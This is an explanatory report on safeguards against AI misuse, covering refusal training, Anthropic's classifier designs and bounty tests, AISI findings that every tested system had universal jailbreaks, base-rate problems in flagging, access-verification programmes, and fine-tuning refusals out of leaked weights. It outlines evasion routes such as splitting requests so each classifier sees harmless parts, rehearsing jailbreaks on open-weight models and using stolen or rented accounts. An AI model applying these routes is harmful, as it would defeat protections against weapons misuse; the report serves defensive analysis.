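Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes defence in depth as general practice among AI developers. Several mediocre safeguards can together stop nearly all attempts if they fail independently. For example, if an attacker has to get past four such layers and each stops 80% of attempts, the share that gets through is 0.2⁴, or 0.16% (about one attempt in 600).

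If one route avoids three of the layers, an attacker who takes it faces only the fourth, and 20% of attempts succeed, 125 times as many as before. Downloading an open-weight model is one such route. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that removing the built-in refusals from these models was trivial and cheap.

If even a tenth of attackers know about the side route, about 2.1% of all attempts succeed, and most of those use that route. Adding a fifth layer to the main route that also stops 80% of attempts would lower the overall rate only to about 2.0%. Closing the side route would bring it back to 0.16%. If nobody can close it, the best remaining option is to strengthen the one layer that covers both routes. Raising the share of attempts that layer stops from 80% to 90% would halve the number that succeed.

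*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a 2024 paper, describes how a single accident defeated three of a bomb's four safety mechanisms. The aircraft carrying the bomb broke up, which disabled two mechanisms, and the fall disengaged a third.

Layers can also share a weakness without sharing a route. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single technique would. The paper is about alignment, but the arithmetic is the same for misuse. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances. For example, if one layer misses 20%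 of attempts, adding a second that misses only 10%, all of which the first also misses, still lets 10% through. Adding an independent layer that misses 40% instead lets 8% through.

This is a particular concern where AI systems check other AI systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, warns that models with a common origin share blind spots, and cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models grow more capable. A classifier derived from the chatbot it guards could miss the same disguised request that the chatbot missed.

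Attackers, unlike accidents, also look for weak points. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that a sufficiently capable attacker can defeat any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so one very secure layer may be a better use of limited money. For example, no collection of consumer antivirus programs would keep out a state's hackers. This is a good argument for concentrating on strong security for model weights, where the likely thieves are states. The argument is weaker when the attackers are amateurs, who may well give up at the second or third obstacle.

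The 0.16% figure applies to a single attempt. With a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 15%, but if defenders catch and exclude the attacker after five, it stays below 1%. Defenders have to notice repeated attempts to stop them, and an attacker can spread them across several AI models and DNA suppliers so that each one looks harmless alone. RAND therefore recommends that companies and governments pool their warning signs. It adds that no single company, agency or country can build the system this requires, so that system probably has one of the longest lead times of any protection.

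## How well do refusals and classifiers stop dangerous requests?

Refusals and classifiers are among the quickest safeguards to build. Since 2024, they have become much better at stopping requests about chemical and biological weapons, where companies have made the most effort, but skilled testers still defeat them. How much that matters depends on how many answers an attacker needs and how soon the company notices the attempt.

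### Refusal training

A language model learns chemistry and biology from the text it trains on. Its developer then trains it further on examples of good behaviour, including refusals to help with weapons. This refusal training leaves the knowledge in place but makes the model less likely to share it when a request resembles those it learned to decline. A jailbreak disguises a request so that it no longer resembles them. Researchers described attacks of this kind more than ten years ago. Anthropic wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

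Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, and refusal training alone stopped 14% of them. Refusal training was therefore a weak barrier to anyone willing to look up a jailbreak. The prompts included many of the most effective known attacks, so the 86% success rate doesn't apply to plainly worded dangerous requests.

Newer models refuse more reliably. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of such a gap can come from how developers build the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so those models do worse on them. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise its training examples, OpenAI took half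 the prompts from an attacking model not used in training.

Even 91.5% is low against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also runs a test that the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. These tests cover only the main model, while a real user would also face classifiers.

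### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's main defense against jailbreaks was to surround Claude with classifiers. The company's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how they were built.

The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted list is needed because a classifier trained only on forbidden topics would block far too much legitimate chemistry.

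To produce training examples, Anthropic had a version of Claude without refusal training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic then translated and reworded these examples or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and used another model to generate new attacks. The training data also included ordinary harmless conversations, so that the classifiers would learn not to flag them. Because a language model writes most of the examples, Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list of categories and generating new data, which is much quicker than collecting real cases.

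The researchers then trained two classifiers. One reads the user's message before Claude answers. The other reads Claude's answer as it appears, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After *k* tokens, it estimates

*p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)*

which is the probability that the whole answer will turn out harmful, given the part written so far. If this estimate ever exceeds a set threshold, the system stops the answer. Nobody can take back text that a user has already read, so the classifier has to predict harm before it is complete. The threshold sets the balance between the two kinds of error. Lowering it catches more attacks and interrupts more honest users.

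### The tests of 2025

The first prototype had a very low threshold for blocking. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent roughly 4,700 hours (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody succeeded, and no participant got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than six of the questions, even across all their attempts.

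The prototype was also unusable, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that strict can resist attack partly by refusing almost anything near the subject. The prototype's success in the bounty programme therefore showed that classifiers could make jailbreaks much harder, but not whether they could do so with a refusal rate that customers would accept.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. On the 10,000 synthetic prompts, it cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while using 23.7% more computing power. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, which is only about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and Anthropic reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for harmless questions about chemistry.

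In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by classifiers for a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. No one got the model to answer all eight test questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a novice trying to make a weapon would have to find that out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses and investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers. But the participants had only a week and modest prizes, and a state could give its specialists far more time and money.

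Partial protection is useful because most plans need more than one answer. Sharma and colleagues used their most successful attacker as a pessimistic benchmark and assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a scientific process. If the steps were independent, an attacker would get detailed help with all ten steps of a process only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). They call their model illustrative, and it probably overstates the protection classifiers provide, because a person who got six good answers out of ten might find the other four in a textbook or from another company's model.

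### The 2026 version

Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the fact that the two classifiers judged the user's message and Claude's answer separately, by making each look harmless by itself. Such jailbreaks can make a model less intelligent, which gives some protection. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), two of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. But the loss varied so much that the researchers expect attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

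The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. A smaller model reduces this by checking every exchange first and passing only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier, which alone decides whether to refuse. A false alarm from the smaller model therefore uses a little more compute but does not inconvenience the user. The smaller model was about a third of the size of the exchange classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average compute per exchange was roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the exchange classifier would use if it read everything. More efficient software and newer models reduced compute further.

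The last change replaced the small model with a probe. As Claude processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Claude has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

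A single odd word can produce a high score, so during training the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time. They also trained the probe not to flag the innocent opening of a conversation that became harmful only later. In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the stronger classifier. A weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier, then determines whether the system refuses.

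Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers tended to misjudge the same exchanges, while the probe's errors overlapped less with theirs. Dung and Mai expected this benefit from combining safety techniques that fail in different circumstances.

The table gives results for the older design and the three that Cunningham and colleagues tried. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

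| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the lower cost. Anthropic estimates in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, which gives a company little financial reason to leave such a filter out.

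Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. In the newer paper's comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, so it is much more reliable than a figure from 5,000 conversations.

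The evidence for greater security is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts. If discoveries were random and independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate, so luck could explain the difference. An improvement is plausible because the exchange classifier fixes a known weakness, but these counts cannot establish its size.

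A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that better attackers would find. No participant found one that made the two-stage version answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### What outside testers found

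The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) employs attackers this skilled and has tested more than 30 advanced models. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. AISI also compared two models released six months apart, and the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse. The time required rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

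Several hours of work is a minor obstacle for a hostile government but a larger one for a novice, who lacks AISI's experience and risks losing their account with each failed attempt. AISI also cautions that it measures only whether a model complies, not whether the answer is correct or a beginner could use it.

Safeguards have improved unevenly. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AISI's findings that models are much better defended against some kinds of request than others, and that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies attributes the gains to companies' investment in measures such as separate classifiers and special training. If he is right, safeguards will not strengthen just because models become more intelligent, and a company that spends nothing on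 them will give attackers an easy alternative, like the one the reseller in Anthropic's chikungunya case found.

Tests in 2026 again found that defences had become stronger but experts could still break them. In February AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This could reduce the expert time that had been the main obstacle. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's specialists also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many turns.

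OpenAI has since added classifiers that read its models' activations, and its monitoring can now consider several conversations together. It also tests each new model against the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. A company that does this stops old attacks from working, but it learns of a new one only when a tester reports it or its monitoring detects it.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about nearly every exchange it flags, because attackers are so rare. In an invented example, a company handles 10 million exchanges a day, 10 of them malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, the rate at which Anthropic's system refused real traffic. It would flag about 5,000 harmless exchanges a day and about 10 malicious ones.

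- Real attempts flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Harmless exchanges flagged: 9,999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are real: 9.9 ÷ 5,010 ≈ 0.2%, or about 1 in 500

Halving the false alarms would nearly double the share of flags that are real, while catching every attacker instead of 99% would barely change it. That share also depends heavily on how many attackers there are, which no company knows. With 1,000 malicious exchanges a day instead of 10, about one flag in six would be real.

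Such weak evidence is enough reason to block one answer, since most honest users lose only a moment, but not to ban an account. An honest user who has 1,000 exchanges a year, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in that year. A company that banned people after a single flag would therefore lose a large share of its honest customers.

Waiting for repeated flags solves much of this problem, but it doesn't separate attackers from people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden list. If false alarms happened at random, the same user would have only about one chance in 6,000 of five or more in a year. They aren't random, though, and a vaccine researcher might set off the classifier every week.

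So a person has to look at the content, and preferably at who sent it. If each of the 5,010 daily flags took five minutes to read, the work would take about 52 full-time reviewers. A large company could afford that, but some reviewers would need scientific training, and people who see 500 harmless cases for each real one may start to dismiss flags out of habit. If the reviewers correctly dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept every real case, about one in six of the remaining cases would be real. That would justify an investigation, but not an automatic ban.

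### Managing misuse when jailbreaks still work

These calculations suggest using classifiers to find suspicious people as well as to block individual answers. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, written mainly by Ryan Greenblatt, sets out how a company might do this. Greenblatt argues that a company can control catastrophic misuse even if all its models can still be jailbroken, because an attacker needs many answers and the company needs to catch only one request.

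For biology, he would remove the most dangerous subjects from the main model's training data and offer them through a separate service. Its users would have to prove who they are and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several different monitoring models would check their requests, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone it caught trying to jailbreak the system or carry out a biological attack, and it would report the would-be attackers to the police.

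Greenblatt supposes that an attacker needs 100 answers and that the monitors, at a false-alarm rate low enough for people to check every flag, catch a skilled attacker's request only 5% of the time. The chance of catching the attacker at least once is then

*1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%*

The same formula reveals where the plan is weakest.

| Answers the attacker needs | Chance of catching the attacker at 5% per request | Detection rate per request needed for a 99% chance |
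|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 30 | 79% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.5% |

Greenblatt acknowledges in a footnote that an AI that occasionally gave a brilliant idea, or pointed to exactly the right source, might be dangerous after only 1 to 30 requests. He doubts that such help would matter much for biological weapons but calls the question a possible crux. His assumption that dangerous help takes many requests fits novices well, but it doesn't fit a trained virologist who is stuck on one problem and whose questions look most like ordinary work.

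A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the essay *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* expects this weakness to grow. Once a model surpasses human experts, a handful of answers could be enough for catastrophic misuse, and states that would now hire an expert would have a reason to attack the model. Greenblatt agrees but suggests that AI may have transformed the world by then. He adds that if specialised biological tools became that powerful sooner, people might screen every request. That might be practical for a tool with a few hundred users, but not for a chatbot.

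The calculation also treats each request as a separate chance of detection. In practice, a jailbreak that gets past the monitors once will probably do so again, so 100 requests using it may give the company little more chance of catching the attacker than one. Greenblatt replies that the attacker first has to find a jailbreak that works, and that the company will notice the failed attempts. The public challenge supports him to some extent, since attackers needed days of visible trial and error that a real company could have cut short. But an attacker could practise first on an open-weight model, where nobody is watching, and Greenblatt wants a company's own testers to try this before anyone relies on the plan.

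More attackers also make it more likely that one gets through. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of avoiding detection, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would avoid it. Greenblatt would therefore want the company to shut down the service or strengthen it considerably if more than three police investigations were open into attempts to build biological weapons with its models.

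Greenblatt was responding to Aidan O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, where a commenter pointed out that Greenblatt's plan still relies on automated monitors. The easier the monitors are to fool, the more requests people have to read. The plan therefore reduces the need for robust models but doesn't remove it. Stronger classifiers, like those Anthropic built, reduce this reading.

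Bans work only if they are hard to evade, and the reseller in the chikungunya case evaded one within days. Without good identity checks, the attacker in Greenblatt's example could get 10 answers from each of 10 accounts, and the only penalty would be a 40% chance of losing each account.

In 2024, Greenblatt thought a company could tolerate missing more dangerous requests for cyber attacks than for biology. Thousands of people already worked as paid hackers, so a model would do harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. He guessed that damage might stay below $100 million as long as fewer than 100,000 criminal requests got through. This argument has held up less well than the one he made about biology. Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step, and one instruction can start hours of work. Long tasks give monitors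 many more actions to check, so a company can still catch the misuse, but it may have only minutes to do so.

How quickly a company responds to a known jailbreak also matters. Greenblatt proposed an automated system that would watch forums where people share jailbreaks and use new ones to retrain the classifiers, with a person approving each change. OpenAI says it now has staff on call around the clock to investigate reports of new jailbreaks. The time between an attacker finding a jailbreak and the company fixing it, which companies rarely publish, may be a better measure of security than whether a jailbreak exists, because AISI's results suggest that one nearly always does.

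### The cost to biologists and security researchers

Even if the average refusal rate is only 0.05%, nearly all the refusals may fall on a small group. In the example above, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5,000 exchanges a day. If these all came from 100,000 exchanges about sensitive biology, it would block 5% of that work, and if there were only 10,000 such exchanges, it would block half. Published evidence suggests this kind of concentration. Sharma and colleagues found more false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers. Readers cannot tell from the 0.05% figure or Anthropic's public summary how often a working virologist is blocked.

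Banning users would add to the burden. Another commenter on Greenblatt's essay imagines a student who engineers viruses to make vaccines, pays for a month's access and then loses it to a false alarm. That student would switch to a company with weaker safeguards and might even pay more. Companies that specialise in biology would then have a commercial reason to keep their safeguards weak.

Security researchers face a similar problem because their requests resemble an attacker's. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks would cause more friction than it ultimately wants. It said they could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI also reports in the system card that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models. Both can be true because the card's figures describe the model without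 the surrounding classifiers.

When a classifier wrongly blocks a defender, a software flaw may stay unfixed while an attacker looks for it with a different model, so false alarms can reduce security. Companies try to limit this by giving vetted users wider access. The remaining false alarms mostly affect honest people who are hard to vet, such as students, independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software.

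## Who should get access to restricted capabilities, and how are they verified?

A defender and an attacker can send the same request, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", the example in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Even a perfect filter could not tell them apart from the request alone, so the company has to learn something about the person asking.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how a model's response to a request can depend on the user's account. In a test, GPT-5.5 refused to write code exploiting a published flaw in widely used web software for an ordinary user, but wrote it for a vetted defender. It refused the defender's next request, which was to run the code against a live target. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, built a tool for that.

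### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started the programme as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests blocked, and research teams could ask to join an invitation-only scheme with more permissive models. In April, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to look for flaws in software without seeing the source code. Customers who wanted this model had to provide further proof that they were defenders.

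OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two levels of access available by August. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers around OpenAI's general models, although the models themselves still refuse some requests. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work. In OpenAI's tests of especially sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login system, removing the classifiers made little difference compared with retraining the model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while the security-trained GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

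Applicants for OpenAI's trusted cyber access show a government identity document and go through customer checks run by an outside company, Persona. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential that is stored on a physical device and is hard to steal with a fake login page. Members without one go back to ordinary access.

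OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue members to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them, so outsiders cannot judge how well it chose. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

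### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began more cautiously, giving Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations in April 2026, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In October it merged this scheme, Project Glasswing, with a separate programme that had reduced the blocks on weaker models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the resulting levels of access.

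| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | What applicants provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of their work, secure logins |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | The above, plus proof of security work, background checks and controlled devices |
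| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | The above, plus an in-depth review carried out with the US government |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of what the first two levels unlock. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Anthropic still blocks some actions at that level, such as deploying ransomware, but an attacker who obtained Red Team Access would face few other filters, so almost all the protection would have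 to come from vetting applicants and monitoring them afterwards.

Anthropic also favours trusted access for biology, but approval does not relax its safeguards there. A check designed for security professionals would not transfer easily to biology. Security testers can cite flaws they have reported publicly and a client's permission for each test. The people in Anthropic's five biological cases were working scientists, so checking their credentials would mostly have confirmed that they were who they claimed to be. Knowing who funds the research and who else can obtain the results would reveal more.

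Anthropic already considers similar questions for cyber access. An earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting an organisation, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

### What a check can establish

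Identity is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original physical document, not a photocopy or screenshot, and may also require a live selfie. This makes false documents harder to use, but a good physical forgery could still succeed. A genuine passport also doesn't show what its holder intends, and someone planning a first attack may have no criminal record.

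Affiliation takes more work to verify because an attacker can register a company. Anthropic asks for the organisation's registration number and prefers evidence it can check itself in public registers. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A criminal group or a state could still set up a front company that qualifies, but it would have to start long before it needed the model.

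Companies rely heavily on the applicant's word to verify the purpose of access. Applicants describe their work, and in-house testing teams confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission. A company could ask applicants to have a code placed on the target server, much as issuers of website certificates do. This would at least prove that somebody who controls the server had agreed.

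Checking people before granting access cannot establish what they will do later, so Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse. It can also narrow or withdraw their access. OpenAI may limit access to its permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them.

### Stolen accounts, rented accounts and insiders

Even an excellent check on applicants fails if someone else can use an approved account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99,000 defenders and 1,000 attackers want a restricted capability. A check that passes 90% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers would admit 89,100 defenders and 50 attackers, 95% fewer attackers than with open access. But if half of the 950 rejected attackers can steal or rent an approved account, 525 attackers will have the capability. Improving the check to pass only 1% of attackers would reduce that number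 to 505. Making accounts harder to steal or rent would be much more useful.

Companies have made some progress against theft. Anthropic now requires Defense Access members to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop allowing keys for Defense Access altogether. The stolen keys that hackers used for about three weeks would have expired within a week under the seven-day rule, although hackers who still had access to the customer's systems might have stolen the replacements. OpenAI's passkey rule also helps protect individual accounts. Organisations can instead attest that their login systems resist phishing, but OpenAI then has to take their word for it.

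A passkey cannot stop a member who willingly passes on an outsider's requests. Anthropic's higher levels limit the number of users, and members need separate approval to serve customers. To enforce these rules, Anthropic has to notice when an account's activity doesn't fit the organisation that holds it. This is difficult when the account belongs to a security firm, whose normal work involves many other companies' systems.

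In April 2026 an insider helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the group relied on a person with permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company. The group guessed the model's online location using details from a data breach at the recruitment company Mercor. Anthropic reported no evidence that the access had gone beyond the outside supplier's systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group asked only for simple things such as websites, to avoid attracting attention, so a classifier that looks for dangerous requests would have had nothing to flag. To catch this kind of misuse, a company needs to check who is using a restricted model, including its own contractors, as well as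 what they ask it.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by giving people a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code, reports flaws and suggests repairs. The customer cannot prompt the model to write an exploit. However, knowing about an unrepaired flaw helps an attacker, so the company still needs to know whether customers are entitled to scan the code they submit.

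### Checks by cloud companies

Many customers use AI models through cloud companies. OpenAI warns that it may then know less about who is making a request and why. Anthropic asks cloud customers to prove that they administer the account they want approved. It offers its access programme to only a limited group on Amazon's Bedrock, because the programme normally requires people to review automated safety flags and Bedrock does not yet allow this.

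When an attacker rents machines to run an open-weight model, only the cloud company can check the customer. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large AI training runs. These requirements would bind companies only if the department issued a final rule.

### Whether verification deters misuse

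The tests of access levels show that OpenAI and Anthropic can withhold capabilities from some accounts and give them to others, but they do not measure deterrence. To measure it, a company would have to compare attempted misuse before and after it introduced a check, and find out whether the attackers had given up or gone elsewhere.

In the chikungunya case, banning the reseller moved at least some of the activity to other companies' models. Moving attackers to weaker models still has some value. None of the cyber attacks in Anthropic's September report used Mythos or Fable, as one would expect if the restrictions were working. But the attackers were succeeding with weaker models, so they may have had little reason to seek stronger ones.

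### Privacy, exclusion and gatekeeping

When Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic says that Persona stores the documents and selfies, that it does not train models on them, and that it shares them only with its fraud-prevention partners or in response to valid legal processes. The exception for legal processes could matter to a researcher who investigates a government's spyware.

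Companies may also be reluctant to let an AI developer keep records of their security work. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a planned system that would automatically monitor for misuse without Anthropic retaining any data. Eligible organisations would store the data in cloud systems they control. This is a good answer for large companies, but it does not help individuals who do not want to hand over a passport.

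Anthropic does not let independent researchers apply for Red Team Access as individuals, however good their record, although OpenAI considers individuals for Daybreak Red. The ordinary safeguards also affect defenders who have not been approved, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have faced high refusal rates.

The companies reply that basic approval is quick and that they subsidise access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and one researcher writes on AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked their work in the morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Subsidies and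 quick approval help those who qualify, but not a skilled volunteer whose work needs a level of access that only organisations can get.

One objection to gatekeeping is that private companies are deciding who may defend themselves with the best tools. OpenAI agrees that making such decisions centrally would be neither practical nor appropriate, and says it wants to rely on objective criteria such as identity checks. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, pointed out that OpenAI's best security tools still required a separate application, which did not feel very different to him from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion.

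Governments are also involved in these decisions. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic vets members of its highest access level together with the US government, so a foreign power grid operator may need US approval to test its own systems with the least restricted models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says the company has given its cyber models to NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure logins, notes that OpenAI is also tightening its limits on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. Hospitals in a country that OpenAI considers high-risk may therefore have weaker tools to defend themselves against the same criminals that hospitals elsewhere face.

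These restrictions work only if someone refuses access, so the objection is strongest against decisions that outsiders cannot examine. Companies could publish how many applicants they reject, by country and type of organisation, and let an independent body hear appeals. Neither step would require giving an attacker a more capable model.

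## What happens to safeguards when model weights are stolen or published?

Classifiers, account checks and monitoring work only when requests pass through the developer's software, so none of them apply when someone runs a copy of the weights elsewhere. The developer cannot see the requests, ban the user or fix a jailbreak in that copy.

A model's tendency to refuse is part of its weights, so it comes with every copy, but whoever holds a copy can train it away. This further training, called fine-tuning, adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples, making the model more likely to answer as the examples do. Examples of helpful answers to forbidden requests weaken the tendency to refuse. The model doesn't have to learn any new biology, because refusal training never removed the biological knowledge already in the weights.

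*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred training steps or fewer consistently undid earlier safeguards built to resist fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the change.

A thief who keeps the stolen weights secret can avoid the company's safeguards, but those safeguards still work on its ordinary customers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can avoid the safeguards.

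### RAND's five security levels

Running a stolen model costs far less than training a leading one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimated that producing 750 words with a leading model took less than half a cent of computing. A thief would also need the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which RAND considers easier to steal than the weights. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing models from Meta and Mistral.

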